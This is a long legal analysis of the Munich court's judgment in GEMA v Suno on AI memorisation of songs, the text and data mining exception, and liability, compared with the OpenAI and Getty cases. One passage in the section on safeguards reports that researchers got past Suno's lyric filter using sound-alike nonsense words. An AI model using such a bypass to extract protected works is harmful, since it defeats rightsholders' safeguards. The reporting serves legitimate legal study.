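Suno asked the court to appoint an expert on whether the six songs, or parts of them, are stored in the model. The judges considered this unnecessary because whether parameters can be a reproduction is a question of law, which experts do not decide. Suno had also offered expert evidence that its model does not work like a large database, but the court had not assumed that it did, or that the outputs were exact copies of training data.

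These reasons don't address the main technical question, which is whether one can infer from a model's output that it has memorised a song. On this question, the judges held that Suno had not responded adequately to the studies GEMA submitted or given another plausible explanation for the outputs. They also found that Suno's expert report contained no facts to support the company's position.

This part of the refusal is open to criticism because the question was central to the case and required technical knowledge, yet the judges answered it largely by reading research papers that one party had selected. Their comment that Suno's model is particularly susceptible shows the risk of this approach, because the study they cited did not establish that.

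An independent expert could have tested the inference more directly. With access to the parameters, the expert could have measured how much more likely the model is to produce the original melodies than other melodies that fit the same words. The expert could also have entered the lyrics of similar songs that were not in the training data. If the outputs resembled those songs just as often, the lyrics would be the likely cause, and the court's reasoning would fail. If the outputs never resembled them, Suno's explanation would be very hard to defend.

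But Suno could have run these tests itself, because it had the model and the training data, while GEMA could use only the public service. GEMA argued that Suno therefore had to explain how the outputs arose, under a German rule that can require a party to give details only it knows. Suno replied that it had already explained enough about how its model works. The judges did not base their finding on that rule, but they did count the lack of a plausible alternative explanation against Suno.

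The refusal matters most for "Rasputin" and "Daddy Cool", whose outputs differ most from the originals. Tests might have shown how much of the resemblance came from the songs and how much from common material. An expert would have been much less likely to change the result for "Forever Young", where almost every note of the verse matches.

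## Is a song stored in a model's parameters a copy in law?

The Munich court found that Suno's model had memorised the six songs, and ruled that the parameters on servers in Germany were therefore reproductions of them. On this view, Suno needed permission to keep the model in Germany even if nobody used it to generate a song. German scholars disagree about whether memorisation makes the parameters a reproduction, and nine months earlier an English court had ruled for an AI company on a question that looks much the same.

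### What counts as a reproduction?

EU law describes reproduction broadly but does not define it. Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive covers direct and indirect, temporary and permanent reproduction "by any means and in any form". The EU Court of Justice interprets these words broadly because the directive mainly aims to give authors a high level of protection.

German courts define a reproduction more specifically, as any physical fixation of a work that can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The Bundesgerichtshof repeated this definition in 2024. A printed photograph makes a work perceptible directly, while a vinyl record does so indirectly because the listener needs a record player.

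A copy can be inexact or temporary. Munich Regional Court I cited earlier decisions that treated digital versions of analogue works, MP3 files and reduced-size preview images as reproductions. In 2011 the EU Court of Justice ruled that even fragments of a broadcast held briefly in a satellite decoder's memory can be reproductions.

### The model on German servers

German copyright law covers only what happens in Germany, so the location of the model mattered. Suno's website runs from the United States, but the company also uses an outside provider with edge servers around the world. These are powerful machines placed close to users so that a song can start playing before the generator has finished it. For users in Germany, the model is stored on edge servers in Germany.

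Suno pointed out that unfinished recordings are automatically deleted from these servers after only a few minutes, and that finished ones go to servers in the United States. That may matter for the outputs, but it does not answer the claim about the model, which remains on the German servers. GEMA added that Suno had at least accepted this location, even if it had not chosen it.

The court then applied the two parts of the German definition. It found a physical fixation because the parameters are data on physical machines. The judges accepted data that express only probabilities, since the directive is meant to cover new technologies. It was enough that the model could use what it had retained from training to generate likely sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce the songs.

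The songs were also indirectly perceptible. GEMA's staff had made them audible with nothing more than Suno's generator, an ordinary device and simple prompts.

This reasoning almost merges the two parts of the definition, because the model's ability to generate a song is both the evidence that the song is fixed in it and what makes the song perceptible. That ability alone would not be enough to make the model a copy. A piano can make "Forever Young" audible but is not a copy of the song, because the notes come from the pianist, whereas a music box that plays the tune is a copy, because the notes come from the pins on its cylinder. The legal conclusion therefore depends heavily on the earlier finding that the melodies came from the parameters and not from GEMA's prompts.

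### Is a model like an MP3 or a JPEG?

The judges compared the model with two kinds of file, one of which is the MP3. An MP3 is much smaller than the original recording because the encoding software discards sounds that people can barely hear. It contains only numbers, and nobody can listen to it without a player. Yet storing a song as an MP3 is a reproduction. The comparison counters two of Suno's objections, that training loses information and that the parameters are not audio.

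The comparison works less well for the kind of information lost. Suno's outputs lack features that anyone can hear in the originals, such as the closing trumpet solo of "Forever Young" and the original key of the chorus in "Rasputin". Preview images, which the court mentioned only in passing, are a better comparison. They visibly lack much of the original's detail, but they are still reproductions if the protected elements survive.

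An MP3 player also produces the same song from the same file every time, and the listener doesn't have to tell it anything about the song. Suno's generator needs a prompt and may produce different recordings from the same one. The variation is the smaller obstacle to calling the stored song a copy, because it comes from the random choice among likely tokens. The court explained in its judgment on OpenAI that the random numbers behind such a choice depend on a starting value, called a seed, and that the same seed always gives the same numbers. An engineer who controlled Suno's system could presumably fix the seed and get the same recording from the same prompt each time.

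The need for a prompt is a more serious difference, because a prompt can contain the work itself. As an example, OpenAI gave the court a prompt it had written with 13 small tasks, such as finding another word for "without breath" and multiplying six by six. Together, the answers formed two lines from the refrain of "Atemlos" and two from another song, "36 Grad". That result proves nothing about what the model had stored, because the user had supplied the words as riddles.

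GEMA's prompts to Suno, by contrast, contained none of the notes, so the MP3 comparison holds reasonably well for these six songs. It would fail for a song that the generator produced only after a user described the melody in detail.

The second comparison was with a progressive JPEG, an image file that stores a rough version of the whole picture first and then adds detail in several passes, so the data for any one part are scattered through the file. The court used this to answer the objection that nobody can point to where a song is in the model. No single parameter has to be a recognisable piece of music, just as no single number in a JPEG has to be a recognisable piece of a photograph.

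But all the numbers in a JPEG encode one picture, and any image viewer can combine them by following a published format. Suno's parameters are used for every song the generator makes, and the court had no evidence about which of them help to produce "Daddy Cool". The owner of a JPEG can also delete it without affecting other pictures, whereas OpenAI told the court that researchers have no way to make a trained model unlearn one text. Still, the difficulty of removing a work from a model is a poor reason to think the work isn't there.

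### Does a copy have to be precisely identifiable?

Suno's best legal argument, based on a legal expert's opinion, was that a reproduction exists only if a particular carrier holds a precisely identifiable form of the work, however someone uses the carrier. A record meets this test because it holds the same song whoever plays it.

Suno argued that the parameters do not contain copies of songs. It said that an ordinary person cannot read a melody from them and that no "parameter player" exists to turn them into sound. In its view, a resemblance might arise only from the path the generator happens to take on one occasion, and making a particular output more likely is not the same as storing a copy of it.

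This argument raises a real difficulty. Training on a song probably makes at least some of its features slightly more likely to appear in outputs. If any increase were enough, a model might count as a copy of almost everything in its training data. The court avoided this result by requiring that the model reproduce a song recognisably in response to simple prompts. It did not say how likely such a reproduction must be.

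The judges gave several answers to Suno. The first concerned *Levola Hengelo*, a 2018 decision in which the EU Court of Justice refused copyright protection for the taste of a cheese because tastes are subjective and nobody can identify them precisely enough. The Munich judges pointed out that this test determines whether something is a work, not whether someone has copied it. The EU court had also named musical works as an example of something that people can identify precisely.

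That is a strong answer to Suno's use of the decision. The judges were less convincing when they added that Suno's test would allow people to store protected pictures as JPEG files. A JPEG is a separate file that shows the same picture in any viewer, so it would easily count as a copy under Suno's test.

Suno also cited the 2011 decision on satellite decoders. It argued that a court may not work backwards from what a device shows to what an earlier part of the system contains. The judges replied that the decision concerns timing. A decoder constantly overwrites its memory, so the EU court asked whether the fragments present at one moment together contain an author's creation. In a model, by contrast, the parameters remain in place. (The English machine translation of the Suno judgment reverses this point and has the model's files being overwritten, but the German original, LG München I, supports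 the reading given here.)

The court held that no "parameter player" is necessary. Suno's generator already makes the songs audible, and the law requires only that people can perceive the work or part of it, not each parameter.

Finally, Suno argued that a copy requires a stable stored state that is independent of context and can be reproduced repeatedly. The judges replied that such a state exists for anyone with full access to the parameters, but did not explain why. Their reply is plausible on repeatability, since an engineer could fix the model's random choices. It is weaker on independence from context, because even an engineer would have to give the model some input to obtain the song.

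The court also said that the law does not require repeatable playback. Section 16(2) of the German Copyright Act mentions it, but parliament added those words in 1965 to widen the reproduction right, by making clear that records and tapes count as reproductions. The EU directive contains no similar condition.

### What German scholars disagree about

The judges acknowledged that German legal scholars are divided, and attributed this partly to different assumptions about the facts. Someone who thinks a model retains only general patterns would deny that it contains copies. But scholars who accept that memorisation occurs can also disagree about the law.

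The commentators the court followed include von Welser, cited for the view that a work can be fixed in mere probability values, and Pesch and Böhme, who supplied the JPEG comparison. Sesing-Wagenpfeil describes memorisation as a path built into the model that is strong enough to describe the protected form of a work. This description requires a threshold for how strong the path must be, which the court left open.

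On the other side, the court cited a commentary by Raue on whether a copy can exist if perceiving the work takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. Pesch and Böhme think it can, and the judges agreed. They reasoned that a work that is hard to access may not be available to the public, but that a copy does not have to be public.

This disagreement did not decide the case, because ordinary users could obtain the songs. It could decide a case about a model whose filters reliably block them. On the court's view, that model would still contain copies and infringe. If a copy had to be accessible to ordinary users, the filters might prevent infringement.

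### The earlier case against OpenAI

The same chamber had first adopted this reasoning on 11 November 2025, in GEMA's suit against OpenAI (case 42 O 14139/24). That case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs:

- "Atemlos", by Kristina Bach
- "36 Grad", by Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate and Ulf Leo Sommer
- "Bochum" and "Männer", by Herbert Grönemeyer
- "Über den Wolken", by Reinhard Mey
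- "Junge", by Jan Vetter
- "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist", by Rolf Zuckowski

"Atemlos" therefore appears in both cases, with its words at issue in the first and its music in the second.

GEMA sued OpenAI's American company and its Irish one, which took over ChatGPT for European users in December 2023. The suit concerned two models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI kept on servers at several European sites, including one in Germany. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained them on the lyrics.

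GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus and individual verses, and made sure it did not search the internet. In some tests they used a customised version with an instruction saying it was an expert who could reproduce song lyrics correctly and completely. The instruction contained none of the lyrics, but it gave the chatbot more help than the court's description of the prompts as "very simple" suggests.

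OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts but reflect relationships between words across all the training data. It said the probability of a particular sequence arises only when a user enters a prompt. LG München I held that it did not matter exactly how memorisation works or whether it is called storing, copying or reflecting. The court found that the lyrics were in the models in a form that allowed their reproduction, and that nobody had to identify a separate set of data for each song's lyrics.

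The court also rejected two defences that did not come up in this form in Suno's case. German law allows the copying of a work that is merely incidental to something else, and OpenAI argued that the lyrics were a minor and dispensable part of its training data. The judges said that this rule requires a main work, and that OpenAI had not explained why a training dataset should count as one. They also refused to infer consent from the lyrics being online, because authors did not have to expect AI training, let alone copies that OpenAI itself described as a "rare bug".

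The court also rejected the text and data mining defence, on grounds it later repeated against Suno. It held OpenAI responsible for the copies in the models and for the lyrics in the chatbot's answers. It ordered the companies to stop the infringement, disclose their revenue and pay damages, but did not set the amount. GEMA lost its claim that attributing altered texts to the lyricists violated their personality rights, and had to pay a fifth of the costs. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

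### What Suno's case adds

Much of the Suno judgment repeats the earlier one almost word for word. For example, it describes users perceiving the songs on a device "with a screen", which suits lyrics better than music. But the court had to extend its reasoning to cover music.

In the OpenAI case, the court defined memorisation as the complete adoption of training data in the parameters. In the Suno judgment, the court kept the word "complete" but explained that it does not refer to quantity, which allowed the court to apply a looser standard to music. Without this explanation, the definition would hardly fit outputs that change a song's tempo, chords or accompaniment.

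The evidence of repetition was also weaker than in the OpenAI case. There, GEMA had given the court further ChatGPT outputs for all nine lyrics, so the judges could say that OpenAI would lose even if the law required repeatable results. GEMA submitted only one output per song against Suno. The court therefore had to rely more on its view that repetition is unnecessary, and on its brief remark about full access to the parameters. If a higher court disagreed on those points, the Suno ruling would be more vulnerable on appeal than the OpenAI ruling.

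### Why did Getty Images lose in England?

On 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London ruled on Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. The photo agency Getty Images had sued over the use of its pictures. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the two rulings as opposites, with the Munich court finding that a model's parameters can contain works and the London court finding that they hold only learned patterns and features. This summarizes the results fairly, but much of the difference comes from how the parties argued their cases.

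Getty originally claimed that Stability infringed copyright by training the model and through its outputs. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports that, by the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and abandoned both claims. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge, Joanna Smith, later had the court's order state that she had not decided those claims.

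Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement. English law prohibits anyone from importing or dealing in an "article" that is an "infringing copy" if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. An article made abroad can count if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because training it in the UK would have involved unlawful copying.

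The judge agreed that an article can be intangible, so an AI model can qualify as one (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not contain copies of Getty's works.

Getty's evidence was very different from GEMA's. The Munich judges compared six songs with six outputs and concluded that the model must have retained the music. Getty had dropped its copyright claim about outputs, and its remaining argument did not depend on showing that any particular photograph was in the parameters. In Tobitt's (2025) summary, Getty argued that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy. The English ruling is therefore weak evidence that an English court would reject a case that, like GEMA's, had proof that simple prompts can retrieve particular works.

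Getty won a narrow trade mark claim because some outputs reproduced its iStock and Getty Images watermarks, as CMS reports. This shows that the model could reproduce a mark that appeared on many training images, but not that it could reproduce any of the photographs.

The legal questions also differed. GEMA relied on the author's exclusive right to reproduce a work, and storing a copy on a German server directly infringes that right. Getty relied on a rule about dealing in infringing articles, so the judge had to interpret the term "infringing copy" in an English statute. The Munich court did not have to interpret that term, and its judgment does not depend on whether making the model in Germany would have been unlawful.

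Some legal disagreement may remain. The Munich judges held that statistical information counts as a copy if it enables a model to reproduce a work recognisably. An English court could accept the same evidence and still describe the parameters as learned patterns that produce a copy only when someone uses them. The High Court did not have to decide a case with such evidence, so it is unclear how far the two courts differ.

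In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, saying that the meaning of "infringing copy" could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) gives the date as 16 December. CMS gives 17 December and names Stability as the recipient, apparently by mistake, since Stability had won on this point and the other accounts name Getty. Hogan Lovells still listed the appeal as pending in May 2026. A win for Getty would not necessarily bring English law closer to the Munich ruling, because the Court of Appeal could hold that a model is an "infringing copy" without finding that it contains any pictures.

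## Why did the exception for text and data mining not protect Suno?

Suno argued that the text and data mining exception, which allows some copying without permission, covered any copies of the songs in its model. Munich Regional Court I found that the model did contain copies and rejected this defence on two grounds, either of which would have been enough. It held that a song that remains in a model does not serve any further analysis, and that Suno had obtained the recordings by circumventing a technical barrier on YouTube.

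The defence concerned only the copies on German servers. Suno had made its training copies in the United States, so American law governed those.

### What the exception allows

Text and data mining is the automated analysis of digital works to obtain information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. A researcher might use software to find out how often a word appears in a million newspaper articles. The software usually has to copy the articles first, which would normally require permission from every publisher. Section 44b of the German Copyright Act, which implements Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, permits such copying under four conditions:

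- The copier makes the copy for the purpose of text and data mining.
- The copier has lawful access to the work.
- The copier deletes the copy when the mining no longer requires it.
- The rightsholder has not declared a rights reservation, which must be machine-readable for online works.

Companies can use this exception for profit without paying the authors. The Munich judges explained that copyright does not protect the mere information in a work, so analysing that information infringes no right. A copy made only for the analysis doesn't harm the author's interest in exploiting the work either.

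Section 60d contains a separate exception for non-commercial research, which authors cannot opt out of. Suno is a commercial company and relied on section 44b.

### The three phases and the LAION case

To decide which copies the exception covers, the court distinguished three phases:

1. The developer extracts the works, converts them into a machine-readable format and assembles the training data.
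2. The developer analyses the data, adds information about them and trains the model.
3. People use the trained model by entering prompts and receiving outputs.

The court held that the exception covers copying in phase 1, which prepares the analysis. The songs in Suno's parameters are copies that arose in phase 2.

The phases come from the legal scholar Gerald Spindler and from the Hamburg Regional Court, which used them in a 2024 ruling on the non-profit association LAION. LAION publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, which developers can use to train image generators. The dataset contains only links to the images, but to build it, LAION downloaded each image and used software to check whether the existing description matched.

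One of the images was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke, which LAION downloaded from a stock agency's website in the second half of 2021. Kneschke sued over that copy and lost in September 2024. He lost again on appeal at the Hamburg Higher Regional Court on 10 December 2025. The appeal judges held that comparing a picture with its description is itself text and data mining, according to a Bundesgerichtshof press release republished in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). They also accepted LAION as a research organisation under section 60d, even though commercial companies can use its dataset.

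The Hamburg appeal ruling in Kneschke v. LAION did not decide whether training a generative model is text and data mining, so the title of Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* is misleading. The Munich judges cited the ruling when they said that the exception applies to AI training, but it supports them only on phase 1.

Kneschke appealed to the Bundesgerichtshof, which scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026 (case I ZR 281/25). On 9 September, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the judges were poised to send questions to the EU Court of Justice. *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026) gives 17 December as the decision date. The judges may therefore ask the EU court for guidance then instead of issuing a final ruling.

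### Why did the exception not cover the stored songs?

Suno argued that it makes no difference whether a copy is made during training or later. The court replied that Article 4 covers only copies made "for the purposes of text and data mining". If training had put only general patterns into the parameters, training would have been ordinary mining. But the model had also retained the songs, and nobody needed those copies for further analysis.

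Suno argued that the official explanation of an earlier German copyright law showed that parliament wanted to permit every copy connected with mining. The judges answered that this law had covered only mining for scientific research. They also saw no reason why the history of a national law should determine the meaning of an EU directive.

The court then considered whether to extend the exception by analogy, which would require an unintended gap in the law and a comparable balance of interests. The judges said that the legislators may have overlooked memorisation, but that the interests are not comparable. A copy in a model permanently affects the author's exploitation of the work, which a copy made for analysis does not, and the exception gives the author no payment in return. The judges also thought it wrong to make authors bear the risk of memorisation, because developers create it.

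One of the judges' supporting arguments is weak. They cited recital 17 of the directive, which describes the harm to rightsholders as "minimal", but that statement refers to the exception for scientific research. The judges had found much the same mistake in Suno's argument.

The duty to delete copies also supports the main argument, which does not depend on that recital. An exception that requires deletion after the analysis can hardly cover a copy that remains in a commercial product. GEMA argued that section 44b does not justify permanent copies, but the court based its decision on the purpose of the copies, not on the duty to delete them.

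The Danish Ministry of Culture's expert group on copyright and generative AI similarly noted that lasting storage in a model's parameters may fall outside the exception, according to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*.

### What if developers cannot prevent memorisation?

The court held that the exception does not apply even if no available technique can prevent memorisation. Suno called this an unconstitutional restriction on a business model that EU and German law approve. The judges replied that neither legal system recognises a right to exploit other people's property for profit without paying. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property as well as the freedom to conduct a business.

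Suno also invoked its users' freedom of information and artistic expression. The judges gave this little weight because Suno could obtain a licence and users could use other music generators that have licences or do not infringe.

Under the ruling, the exception can still protect developers whose models do not memorise recordings. A developer may copy recordings to assemble training data if it has lawful access to them and nobody has reserved the rights. If training then extracts only patterns, the model's parameters contain no copies that need an exception. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) read the same chamber's earlier judgment in this way, and concluded that the exception enables AI training as long as it doesn't lead to memorisation.

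However, two passages in the Suno judgment could support a stricter rule. The judges wrote that the exception covers copies in phase 1 but not in phase 2. Read literally, this would also exclude the temporary copies a computer makes when it loads data into its memory during training. But the court's reasons apply only to works that remain in the parameters. Temporary copies serve the analysis, and the judges mention storage in working memory as a typical preparatory step.

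The judges also wrote that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover "training models with copyrighted training data" (in translation). Taken literally, this could mean that a developer whose large model memorised a few works loses the exception for every work in the training data. That would be hard to reconcile with the court's view that the exception covers phase 1. A narrower reading fits the rest of the judgment better: a copy in the parameters is an infringement even if it was unavoidable. The court did not need the broader rule to decide the case, since Suno's phase 1 copying was not in dispute under German law.

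Developers may not know which works a model will memorise until they have trained it, so even on the narrower reading they cannot be sure in advance that the exception will cover the result.

### Did Suno have lawful access to the recordings?

The second ground was that Suno lacked lawful access to the songs, which it ripped from YouTube by getting past the rolling cipher that hides the files' addresses. Under the directive, a person has lawful access to a work if, for example, it is freely available online or a licence allows access. The court held that this does not include works obtained by unlawfully circumventing access barriers. Section 95a of the German Copyright Act prohibits circumventing effective technical measures that protect copyrighted works. The Munich judges classified the rolling cipher as such a measure, citing a 2024 decision of the Hamburg Higher Regional Court.

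Suno objected that the cipher could not be effective because Suno had circumvented it. The court rejected this, reasoning that a measure nobody could circumvent would need no legal protection.

A better objection is that anyone can listen to the songs on YouTube for free. The cipher prevents downloading but not listening, so Suno arguably had lawful access and then made an unlawful copy. Suno drew this distinction in its arguments about American law. Section 95a does not resolve the issue, because it protects measures against copying as well as measures against access, so someone could breach it and still have lawful access to the work.

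The judges acknowledged that people can listen to the songs on YouTube but treated downloading as a separate kind of access. That is reasonable because text and data mining requires a file, and YouTube had not offered one. But the judges did not explain why access to the work should mean access to a downloadable file. A paywall would have made the question easier, since it stops people from seeing the work at all. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an adviser to the EU Court of Justice thinks scraping past a paywall can breach press publishers' rights.

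In the LAION case, by contrast, the stock agency's terms prohibited automated programs, but the Hamburg appeal judges still considered the preview image lawfully accessible because it was available online. The two rulings are compatible if a technical barrier can remove lawful access but a written prohibition alone cannot.

This ground is narrower than the first because it does not affect a developer who trains on licensed recordings or files that are free to download. But where it applies, it is broader, because it also excludes the copying in phase 1 from the exception. If Suno had trained its model in Germany on the same files, the exception would not have protected it even if the model had memorised nothing.

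### Had anyone reserved the rights?

GEMA had a third argument against the exception, which the court did not need to decide. It said that GEMA and YouTube had both declared rights reservations, and it pointed to four of them:

| Reservation, according to GEMA | Suno's objections |
|---|---|
| A notice in the legal section of GEMA's website | It was not explicit and machine-readable, data-collecting programs would not find it there, and it was not attached to particular songs |
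| YouTube's robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which parts of a site to avoid | It did not list the path for downloading files until at least June 2025, and YouTube had no authority to reserve the rights |
| The ban on scraping in YouTube's terms of service | YouTube had no authority |
| The rolling cipher, as an implied reservation | YouTube had no authority |

Suno also submitted screenshots to show that YouTube displayed no restriction next to the songs. It said it had collected the recordings between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, so later changes to robots.txt would not help GEMA.

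The parties disputed whether YouTube had the authority to reserve the rights, because only a rightsholder can do so and YouTube holds only a non-exclusive licence. GEMA replied that its terms require licensees to declare reservations. Suno answered that GEMA had not shown that it required this of YouTube, and that the tariff GEMA cited covers only live and scheduled streams, not on-demand videos.

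GEMA's authority could also be a problem. GEMA relied partly on the composers' agreements about AI, but the earliest of these came after Suno had collected the songs. For the relevant period, GEMA would probably have to rely on its older, general agreements with the composers.

The parties also disagreed about the burden of proof. GEMA said that Suno had to prove that no reservation existed, or at least disclose where it had found each recording and what reservations the source had declared. Suno said that GEMA had to prove that each song had a valid, machine-readable reservation at the time of copying.

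The LAION appeal gives some support to Suno's position. Kneschke lost on this point because he had not shown that the agency's reservation, written in ordinary language, was machine-readable in 2021. *Text and data mining for AI training*, an analysis by the law firm Hannes Snellman, reports that the first court had suggested ordinary language could count if technology existed to detect it. The appeal court also required that machines be able to interpret the reservation.

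Under this standard, the result could still differ for recordings collected in 2023 or 2024, because by then language models could interpret a website's terms far better than the software of 2021 could. GEMA's notice would remain the weakest of the four, since a program that collects songs from YouTube does not need to visit GEMA's website. The robots.txt file looks stronger because it is meant to instruct such programs, but its exact wording at the time would matter.

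These questions could decide the case if a higher court rejected both of the Munich court's grounds.

### Why did the EU AI Act not help?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including rights reservations under the 2019 directive. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training data. Suno argued that a provider who meets these duties needs no licences. In its view, the duties make sense only if companies may sell models in the EU without licensing everything in the training data.

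The court found that Suno had misunderstood how the AI Act relates to copyright law. The Act refers to the copyright exception but does not define or widen it, and according to one of its recitals, the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright. The summary of training data is meant to help rightsholders discover and pursue infringements. If publishing it made the copying lawful, rightsholders would lose the rights that the summary is supposed to help them enforce.

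Suno also relied on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. But the code's copyright chapter says that following it "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". Those duties also did not take effect until 2 August 2025, more than six months after GEMA sued.

Suno was right that the AI Act assumes some training on unlicensed works is lawful. Otherwise, the Act's requirement that developers respect reservations of rights would be pointless. The Munich court also accepted that the exception covers some copying for AI training, but the Act's assumption does not settle whether the exception covers songs that remain in a finished model.

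### Was the exception meant for generative AI?

The best argument for a broader exception starts with the directive's definition of text and data mining, which covers "any automated analytical technique" that generates information from digital text and data. Training a model fits this definition well. The definition lists patterns, trends and correlations only as examples, so the information may also include a model's parameters.

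The history of the exception also supports this reading. The European Commission published an AI strategy in 2018, a year before the directive, and the directive says that EU law should be "future-proof". When Germany adopted section 44b, the official explanation mentioned machine learning as a basic technology for AI. *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, considers it settled that the exception is relevant to AI training.

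On this view, a song in the parameters is an unintended by-product of permitted analysis. If such by-products infringe copyright and developers cannot prevent them, the exception gives the developers of large models little security. Legal scholars have warned against narrow rules. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* says that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by multinational companies from outside Europe, without ensuring that creators consent or receive a fair share of the revenue.

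The Munich court accepted most of this history but not the last step. The exception allows copying as a means of analysis, and a by-product that lets the public hear the song again is not such a means. The IPKat makes the related point that no exception covers "AI training" as such. The law exempts particular acts for particular purposes, and training can involve other acts. This reading of the text is more convincing, even though it makes the exception less useful to developers.

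Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU Court of Justice, has since discussed the exception in more depth in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (3 November 2026), which concerns a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, *Like Company v Google*. EU law allows copyright exceptions only in special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm the rightsholder. Szpunar concluded that this test does not prevent the exception from covering copies made to train language models.

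This supports Suno's general argument about training, but even if the exception covers the copying needed for training, it may not cover a song that remains in the model afterwards. Szpunar's views on training were also partly provisional, and the judges may not address them. He advised the Court to declare the questions about training inadmissible because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, according to the CJEU's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Even if the Court adopted the broadest view of mining, Suno would still need to overcome the finding that it lacked lawful access to the songs.

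## Is the company or the user responsible for an infringing recording?

GEMA's own staff and lawyers requested the six recordings, so Suno argued that GEMA alone was responsible for them. Munich Regional Court I instead held Suno directly responsible, because its model, not GEMA's prompts, had determined the music. The ruling covers prompts that contain only lyrics, a title and a style. The court did not decide who is responsible when a user supplies the melody.

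### Suno's case

Suno argued that it supplied a tool, and that providing software or infrastructure does not by itself make a company an infringer. Its generator produces nothing until a user enters a prompt. GEMA had deliberately entered the complete lyrics of well-known songs, which Suno said broke the causal link between its own conduct and the recordings.

Suno also argued that a company communicates a work to the public only if it acts deliberately, knows the consequences and plays a central role. It said that GEMA had played that role. Suno said that it had designed the generator to create new music and did not know of any memorisation in its model. It argued that knowing in general terms that some users might infringe copyright was not enough.

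Suno pointed to several safeguards. Its terms of service prohibit users from entering copyrighted material or generating songs that could infringe other people's rights. Filters block the exact lyrics of protected songs, and the company restricts artists' names, producers' audio signatures and uploads of recordings. Anyone who finds an infringing song can report it through a takedown procedure.

GEMA answered that users commonly entered original lyrics, regardless of the terms. It cited YouTube tutorials, including one titled "Turn Famous Songs into Cash with Suno AI Remixes LEGALLY!" It also cited a Reddit post from February 2025, a month after it sued, in which a user was surprised by an error message after entering original lyrics. The post fits GEMA's claim that the filters came later, but a single post cannot establish the date.

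The safeguards also have gaps. Roh and colleagues got past the lyric filter with nonsense words that sounded like the original lyrics. A takedown procedure helps only after someone has found the song, and rightsholders are unlikely to find an unpublished song because it is accessible only through its direct web address.

### Why did the court hold Suno responsible?

The court applied a different test to each right. For reproduction, German courts use the criminal law distinction between a perpetrator, here the person who technically produces the copy, and someone who merely assists. For communication to the public, EU law distinguishes between those who give the public access to a work directly and those who only help others do so.

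Under the first test, the judges asked who had control over the copying. Suno had chosen the songs as training data, designed and trained the model, and offered it to users. GEMA's prompts specified a general style but no melody, harmony or rhythm. The judges held that a user who merely starts the process with such a prompt is not the one who copies.

They contrasted the generator with an internet radio recorder. The Bundesgerichtshof held in 2024 that the user of such a recorder makes the copy and the service only provides the equipment. The user chooses a broadcast, just as GEMA's staff chose a song by entering its title and lyrics. But a recorder copies music from a radio station, whereas the music in GEMA's recordings came from Suno's model. The generator is more like a jukebox, which the owner fills with records before any customer picks one.

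This reasoning depends on the finding that the model had memorised the songs. If the lyrics had determined the melodies, GEMA would have supplied the decisive part itself.

On communication to the public, the judges held that Suno gave users direct access to the songs, so they saw no need to consider further criteria, such as whether Suno played a central role and acted deliberately. Suno argued that these criteria always apply, so the judges examined them anyway and found them satisfied. Users could retrieve the songs only because of how Suno had trained its model, and Suno ran the service for profit.

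The court's main argument, that Suno acted directly, is stronger than its argument that Suno acted deliberately. For the second, the judges relied on the 2021 research on memorisation, the public tutorials on making cover versions, and Suno's circumvention of YouTube's cipher. The research concerned text, and the tutorials show what users were doing rather than what Suno knew. Circumventing the cipher shows that Suno took the recordings deliberately, but not that it intended the public to hear them again. The court did not, however, require Suno to know which songs users could retrieve.

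The distinction also affects how much the safeguards matter. In assessing responsibility under German law, the judges did not weigh the filters or the takedown procedure, and they dismissed the terms of service as irrelevant to memorisation. If a higher court treated Suno as an indirect participant, it would probably have to consider whether Suno had done enough to prevent infringement.

### What if the user supplies the melody?

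The ruling clearly applies when a user enters a song's lyrics, title and general style, even if the user repeats the prompt many times.

A user could instead write out the melody of "Forever Young" note by note, or steer the generator towards it over several rounds of corrections. The judges suggested that control might then pass to the user. In the English translation, this might happen if the user "triggered" the output, but the judges also said that merely triggering an output is not enough, so they presumably meant prompts that dictate or provoke the result.

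The court did not decide such a case, and Suno would not necessarily escape responsibility in one, because its system would still produce and store the recording. The user might also supply only the first few bars, and the model would then complete the melody from its parameters. Under the court's reasoning, it would make sense to ask which of the song's original elements came from the user and which from the model, but the judgment gives no rule for mixed cases.

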